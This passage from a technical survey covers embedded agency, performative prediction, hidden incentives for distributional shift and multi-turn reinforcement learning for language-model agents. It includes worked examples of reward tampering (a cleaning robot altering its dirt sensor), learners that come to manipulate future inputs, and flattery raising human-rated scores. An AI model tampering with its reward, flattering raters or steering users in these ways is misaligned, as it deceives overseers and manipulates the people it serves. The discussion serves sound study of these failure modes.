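They also concede that an ordinary agent with a single hypothesis, the percept half of ρ, can imitate their ideal planner. The two agents would make identical choices. But they would differ if they explored by acting on hypotheses drawn at random, because the imitation has only one to draw.

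### The big world hypothesis

Meulemans and colleagues give their agents unlimited computation, whereas research on continual learning starts from the fact that any real agent is much smaller than its world. According to the big world hypothesis, such an agent may be unable to store the best fixed policy and should keep adapting instead.

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) derive the agent's limits from its place in the world. Their environment can run any computation, and each part of it changes according to the same local rule. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black or white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is a pattern in a finite region of the environment.

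An agent that occupies a finite region of its environment has finitely many states, which limits what it can do. An agent with 20 bits of memory has 1,048,576 internal states. If its input never changes and it follows fixed rules, it must return to an earlier state within that many steps and then repeat itself. It therefore can't wait two million steps before pressing a button for the first time. A larger memory would allow a longer wait, but any finite memory sets a limit.

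Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that if everything that affects the agent's internal state passes through its inputs, the agent is equivalent to one interacting with an infinite-state POMDP. An agent can therefore be part of its environment and still fit the standard model. The condition would fail for a robot whose memory someone could damage directly.

Interactivity is a proposed goal that rewards behaviour that is complex but predictable from the agent's own past. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest program that does so when given the past. In the version that agents can approximate, an agent that stops learning does worse than it could, however large it is. This is largely because interactivity is measured as the improvement in predictions that comes from continued learning. The result doesn't show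 that an agent with an ordinary goal must keep learning forever.

In one experiment, agents observed only their own actions and tried to keep interactivity high. Deep networks with the common ReLU activation function failed. Deep linear networks, which are less expressive, succeeded, and larger ones did better.

### Where to draw the boundary

In the Game of Life, the agent's region is just a set of cells that an observer has chosen. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether any system is an agent also depends on the observer. Under the definition they start from, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on choices the observer makes beforehand. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could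 count as pursuing that temperature as a goal, unless the observer has a principle that excludes such goals.

The boundary between agent and environment matters most for decision models. Abel and colleagues cite work by Nan Jiang on a learning program made up of a neural network and a random number generator. One can count the whole program as the agent, or only the last few layers of the network. Jiang showed that this choice can change basic quantities, including the optimal policy.

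In Death in Damascus, for example, the best policy is random if the coin is part of the agent, but deterministic if the coin is part of the environment and the agent observes how it lands. The deterministic policy is to stay on heads and flee on tails. The traveller behaves the same way under both descriptions, and both require that Death cannot foresee the toss.

Abel and colleagues argue philosophically and leave a formal definition and proof to later work. Even if they are right, some boundaries are more useful than others. Drawing the boundary around the code, for example, works better for a chess program, whose moves depend on almost nothing else, than for a robot, which needs its battery to keep running.

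### Putting the agent's hardware into the state

An MDP's state can include the agent's own body, battery and memory, and this works for many purposes. For example, a designer can add a state for a broken arm, with its own transition probabilities, and value iteration will then weigh the risk of damage against the reward.

The state can also include the device that measures reward. Suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward of 1 per step for cleaning, but can use one step to alter its dirt sensor and then receive 2 on every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, cleaning is worth 10 and altering the sensor is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. Tampering is therefore optimal, even though the MDP describes the problem correctly. If the designer defines the reward by the actual state of the floor instead of the sensor reading, tampering only wastes time. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement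 Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2021) examines when an agent has an incentive to tamper with its reward function or the function's inputs, and gives design principles that remove both incentives.

Changes to the agent's program are harder to model. Value iteration assumes that the agent will choose the best action in every later state, including states where someone has replaced its program. The designer can correct this by giving those states the transition probabilities that the new program would produce, but must anticipate each replacement.

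The remaining difficulty is that the MDP places the computation of the policy outside the world it describes. Value iteration compares all the actions in each state. But if the state includes the agent's complete running program, the state already determines the next action or its probability. The MDP's entries for actions the program will never take then describe events that can't happen. A designer can still fill them in by imagining the robot running a different program. But the robot, which is inside that world, would have to work out what would follow from an action that its own program rules out, which is the five-and-ten problem again.

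A robot's memory is also too small to hold a complete policy table if the MDP's state includes the contents of that memory. A robot with 100 bits of memory, for example, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible memory states, so its table needs at least 10³⁰ entries. The robot could store a short formula for its policy instead, but few policies have one.

### Conceptual problems and limits of computation

A faster computer or a larger memory would ease the storage problem and the limits that Lewandowski and colleagues describe, but would never remove them. It would not help with the five-and-ten problem, where the agent goes wrong because it searches for long enough, or with Newcomb's problem, where the arithmetic is trivial and the disagreement is about what counts as an effect of the agent's choice. Demski and Garrabrant also ask how an agent can trust a more capable successor, a question for which they know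 only limited models.

The grain-of-truth problem is partly conceptual and partly computational. Reflective oracles address the conceptual part by showing that agents can model one another without contradiction. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how agents could do this, even approximately, without a shared oracle, and they expect that in any practical version the true environment won't be among the hypotheses an agent considers.

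Limited computation also creates a conceptual problem, because an agent can be uncertain about what follows from things it already knows. For example, someone can know all the rules of chess without knowing who would win under perfect play. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it assumes that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs. Bayesian beliefs are supposed to keep an agent from accepting any set of bets that guarantees a loss, but an agent that hasn't worked out all the consequences can't rule out every such set. Demski and Garrabrant describe an early alternative called logical induction, which only requires beliefs to be safe against bets that someone could compute quickly.

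## Systems modelled as passive that change what they observe

Most prediction systems in use rest on a far simpler model than AIXI, because their designers assume that the system cannot affect the source of its data. But drivers take the roads that a traffic forecast lists as clear, and a bank that charges risky customers more interest makes them more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

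Developers usually deal with the resulting changes in their data by repeatedly retraining the model on new data and releasing it. Each time, they treat the environment as passive, although it reacts to every release.

### Stable and optimal models

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that examples come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution D(θ) that depends on the parameters θ of the model in use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on an example z, its performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

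PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all models. A performatively stable model only has to do at least as well as any other model on the data that the stable model induces, so retraining on that data gives the same model back. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that nobody can use that data to refute the stable model's optimality.

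Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same formula can describe a news site that shows readers sport and politics. Given equal prominence, readers would click on 70 per cent of sports stories and 30 per cent of political ones. The site's model has one parameter θ, and predicts click rates of 0.5 + θ for sport and 0.5 − θ for politics. Stories with higher predictions get more prominence, which changes the real click rates to 0.5 + m and 0.5 − m, where

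m = 0.2 + 0.25θ

With squared error as the loss, the performative risk is

PR(θ) = (0.25 − m²) + (m − θ)² = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.5θ²

The first bracket measures how unpredictable a click is, and the second measures how far the predicted rate is from the real one. A stable model predicts the real rates, so θ = 0.2 + 0.25θ, which gives θ ≈ 0.267. The performative risk is lowest at θ = 0.4.

| Model | Predicted click rate for sport | Real click rate for sport | Performative risk | Lowest loss any model could have on the same data |
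|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence (θ = 0.2) | 70% | 75% | 0.190 | 0.188 |
| Stable (θ ≈ 0.267) | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 | 0.179 |
| Optimal (θ = 0.4) | 90% | 80% | 0.170 | 0.160 |

The optimal model exaggerates, but this moves so many readers towards sport that clicks become easier to predict. A developer who compared the model with the recorded clicks would replace it with θ = 0.3, and the loss would then rise to 0.175. This is again the difference between external and policy regret. The stable model has no external regret but a policy regret of about 0.009 per story shown, while the optimal model has an external regret of 0.01 and no policy regret.

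The two kinds of model can be much further apart. Suppose readers like sport and politics equally but prominence matters more, so that m = 0.8θ. The only stable model is then θ = 0, which predicts a click rate of 50 per cent for every story and has a risk of 0.25, the highest of any θ. A site that predicted a click on every sports story and on no political one (θ = 0.5) would be right nine times in ten and have a risk of 0.10. Retraining would lower θ to 0.4, then 0.32, and so on towards the stable model at 0.

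*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) therefore proposes minimising performative risk directly, and gives conditions under which this is practical. It's not obvious that anyone should want to do this for the news site, because the low error comes from steering readers.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a unique stable model under three conditions:

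- **The data respond gradually.** If θ changes by some amount, the distribution D(θ) moves by at most ε times that amount. They measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other if probability were a pile of sand.
- **The loss is strongly convex.** It curves upwards in θ at a rate of at least γ everywhere, so there is a single, well-defined minimum.
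- **The loss is smooth.** Its slope in θ changes by at most β per unit of change in the model or the example.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the process converges if ε < γ/β. In the first news example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 1/4. Retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625 and so on, and each round reduces the distance to a quarter of its previous value.

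Retraining can fail if any one of the conditions does not hold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. In data from Wisconsin, the graduation rate jumps at the cut-off, so outcomes do not change gradually with the predictions. An example from the 2020 paper is in effect an extreme version, where every student graduates if the prediction is below 1/2 and no student graduates otherwise. No single prediction is stable in this case. If the schools predict 0, everyone graduates, so they retrain and predict 1. Nobody then graduates, so they retrain and predict 0 again.

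### Randomising over many models

A stable model can be hard to find even when one exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that if predictions have a strong enough influence, finding one belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient algorithm.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by using several models at random. The developer runs any online learning algorithm with low external regret, keeps every model it produces over T rounds, and then picks one of them at random for each new case. On the data this mixture brings about, no single model would have an average loss lower by more than

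Regret_T / T

The theorem needs no assumption about how people respond to the model, because regret guarantees already cover an adversary who sees the learner's choice before setting the loss, and the population can be treated as that adversary. Each example also comes from the distribution that the current model induces, so the recorded losses match the expected losses on average.

In the school example, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest batch makes the predictions approach 1/2, which is also the optimal prediction. The predictions are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on.

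Farina and Perdomo extend the result to data that depend on every model released so far, as when a music service gradually shapes its listeners' taste. The theorem is now very general, but stability means only low external regret. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat meets this definition, as does the owner who keeps a fishery depleted. The theorem explains why retraining need not run out of control, but leaves open whether people would have been better off under a different model. Farina and Perdomo point out that in the worst case a stable solution has the highest possible performative risk.

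Learning about a population from a sample is also harder when people react to the predictions made about them. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app whose developer draws conclusions about future users from existing ones, while both groups react to the app's predictions. In the worst case, the sample appears to confirm the predictions while the wider population contradicts them. The paper finds a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

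### Myopic learners that invest in the future

A learner trained only for immediate accuracy gets no credit for making its readers more predictable later, so a developer might expect it not to influence them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this expectation in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in an algorithm's input data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. They call an incentive hidden if acting on it would improve the learner's score but the learner does not learn to do so.

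Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately and reduces the next reward by 1. Constant cooperation therefore averages 0 per step, and constant defection averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so a properly myopic learner should defect. Cooperation counts as a failure here because it means the learner is giving up present reward to improve its future situation.

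A standard algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from its rewards almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune learning algorithms that trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. Each learner still had a discount factor of 0, but they often cooperated when the population was large and replacement was frequent.

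Selection over several steps favours learners whose earlier cooperation has paid off. This can't be the whole explanation, because cooperation also appeared when learners were replaced after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its current reward is higher and it is more likely to survive.

A similar correlation can mislead a single learner without any selection. Q-learning keeps an average reward for each action. A learner that mostly repeats its last action usually defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, so cooperation can look at least as good as defection. When the learner started with one invented memory of a bad result from defecting, and its first step counted as following cooperation, it ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs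 with a discount factor of 0. Without this artificial start, Q-learning always learned to defect.

The remedy tested, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its cooperation. With this change, all 30 Q-learning runs passed. Under population-based training, cooperation fell almost to its original level, although it still reached 20 per cent in some settings with only ten learners.

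Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Seeing an article increased a reader's interest in similar ones, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made predictions more accurate, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Above 60 per cent accuracy, systems trained this way changed their readers more than equally accurate systems trained without it. Context swapping did not help here. Because the influence was built into the simulation, the results show that a change in training can increase such effects, but not how large they are on real sites.

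### Signals that the model does not change

Later work shows that retraining can also filter out a model's influence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video x. Its prediction fₜ(x) affects how prominently the video appears, so the average watch time is

αf*(x) + βfₜ(x)

where f*(x) is the video's quality, which the platform cannot change. If the developer adds a penalty of strength δ for large predictions, retraining gives

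fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ) / (1 + δ)

This converges whenever |β| is less than 1 + δ, even if the platform's influence β is much larger than α. With α = 1 and β = 9, predictions would grow about ninefold each round without a penalty. With a penalty of δ = 18, they settle at f*/10. This is far below the real watch time of 1.9f*, but the predictions still rank the videos by quality.

The result depends on a signal that the model cannot influence. In the simulation by Krueger and colleagues, past recommendations shape what readers like, so there is no fixed taste for retraining to recover. The ranking can also be wrong if prominence helps some videos more than others.

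Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on text from earlier models. If a share λ of each new training set is generated text and the rest is real, the model's distance from the real distribution is multiplied by λ each round. At 90 per cent generated text, about 12 per cent of the original error remains after 20 rounds. If developers also keep all the old text, the error falls much more slowly, and halving it eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds. These figures assume unlimited data and a perfect fit in every round, so they leave out sampling errors that could build up in practice.

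### Language models as one-step and many-step agents

Developers of language models also train them with rewards, and then have to decide how much of the model's influence to include in the formalism. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey, set out two options. They describe preference-based fine-tuning, which rewards the kinds of response people prefer, as an MDP with a single step:

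⟨S, A, P, R, T = 1, γ = 1⟩

They describe the training of agents that use tools as a POMDP with many steps:

⟨S, A, P, R, γ, O⟩

S, A, P, R and γ are the five parts of an MDP, T is the number of steps, and O determines what the agent observes.

| | Preference-based fine-tuning | Training of tool-using agents |
|---|---|---|
| State | One prompt | A changing situation that the agent sees only in part |
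| Action | A text | A text, or an operation such as a web search |
| What follows | The episode ends | A new state, with probability P(s′ \| s, a) |
| Reward | One score for the response | A reward for completing the task, sometimes with smaller ones for progress |
| Goal | Highest expected score | Highest expected discounted total |

The one-step version is a contextual bandit with the prompt as context. Responses may affect what a user asks next or whether they return tomorrow, but the bandit model omits those effects.

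The many-step version includes the effects of tools, but Zhang and colleagues assume that text alone leaves the environment's state unchanged. This is reasonable for an agent's private notes, but less so for a message to a person, who may act on it. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general POMDP in which any action can change the state and the agent's choice depends on the whole history.

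### An experiment with multi-turn training

In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained small open models on tasks that take many turns, such as using websites, searching for answers and making objects in a text-based game. They gave the models no example solutions. At the end of each episode, the environment returned a score between 0 and 1 for how well the agent had completed the task.

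They also tested a schedule that starts with a low turn limit and raises it in stages. The table gives success rates for Qwen-2.5-7B, which has seven billion parameters.

| Task | Before training | After ordinary multi-turn training | After training with a rising limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting game | 42% | 89% | 91% |
| Search questions | 18.75% | 34% | 38.25% |

On a set of website tasks, the rising limit on turns increased the model's score from about 10 to 26 per cent. Gains were largest in simulated worlds with clear rules. In the search tasks, agents allowed ten turns from the start improved quickly and then collapsed, while agents allowed five learned steadily but soon stopped improving. The rising limit avoided both problems.

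The starting model is the same throughout, so the gains come from training. But the experiment didn't include a model that received the same amount of one-step training, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the many-step formalism. The comparison of turn limits is more informative, and suggests that a longer horizon helps only once the agent can handle short tasks.

An agent rewarded only at the end of a task learns nothing from tasks it never completes, as with the combination lock. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) report that their starting model could solve 69 per cent of a set of coding problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. The best standard method reached a success rate of 64 per cent, while their own method, which makes the agent write down varied strategies before it acts, reached 73 per cent.

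### What the many-step version leaves out

The environment in these experiments reacts to the agent, but only within limits the developers control. Xi and colleagues restore each web server to its initial state after every episode, so an agent that makes a wrong purchase or deletes a file loses only that episode's reward.

The developers also fix the reward in advance. A program checks whether the agent has completed the task, and nothing the agent does changes the standard. But a person who judges an assistant's work over several months may come to want different things, partly because of what the assistant has told them.

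During training, the effects of each action stay inside the environment. Every copy of the environment in AgentGym-RL serves a single agent, so a post on a simulated forum reaches nobody else. After release, many copies of an agent may write to the same forum, and their posts may end up in the next model's training data. The POMDP for a training episode includes neither effect, even if it describes the episode perfectly.

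Testing on live systems would reveal more of these effects, but Liu and colleagues warn that it is expensive and may have irreversible side effects. Instead, they train a simulator on records of earlier agents and run the new agent inside it. Unlike recorded share prices, the simulator responds to the agent's actions. But its responses stay close to those in the records, so it is a poor guide to consequences that no earlier agent caused.

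### The case for deliberately myopic training

Krueger and colleagues argue that a myopic learner has no incentive to change its future inputs, because such changes can improve only later rewards. This makes myopia attractive when designers can't list every form of manipulation they want to prevent. If a news site rewards its system only for the current prediction, the system gains nothing by making readers more extreme, by any route. It also gains nothing by keeping readers' opinions fixed, which would be a problem if a good argument should change them.

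One limit of myopia is that it removes the incentive to influence readers, but a system can influence them without one. In the first news example, each round of retraining only fits the latest data, yet the stable model raises the click rate for sport from 70 to 76.7 per cent.

Immediate rewards can also encourage manipulation. If a person scores each response as soon as they have read it, flattery can raise the score. A discount factor of 0 does not prevent this, because the influence and the reward occur in the same step.

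Setting the discount factor to 0 also does not guarantee myopia, as the experiments with population-based training showed. A company could recreate those conditions without noticing if it trained on each response separately, released several versions of its assistant, and kept the one whose users returned most often. This selection would reward long-term influence on users, even though no individual training step does.

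Most obviously, myopia makes an agent less competent. A myopic owner depletes the fishery, and a myopic agent has no reason to open a booking page if only the completed booking earns a reward. Designers can reward intermediate steps, but only if they know in advance which steps are useful, and a general-purpose agent is meant for tasks where they don't know this.

Training in episodes that reset is a compromise between the two. The agent gets credit for consequences within a task but not for later ones, and the reset stops it from benefiting later from changes it has made. This works only while one episode cannot affect the next. If an agent keeps notes from one task to the next, or meets the same users again, its earlier actions can affect later rewards, and training can favour actions that increase those rewards.
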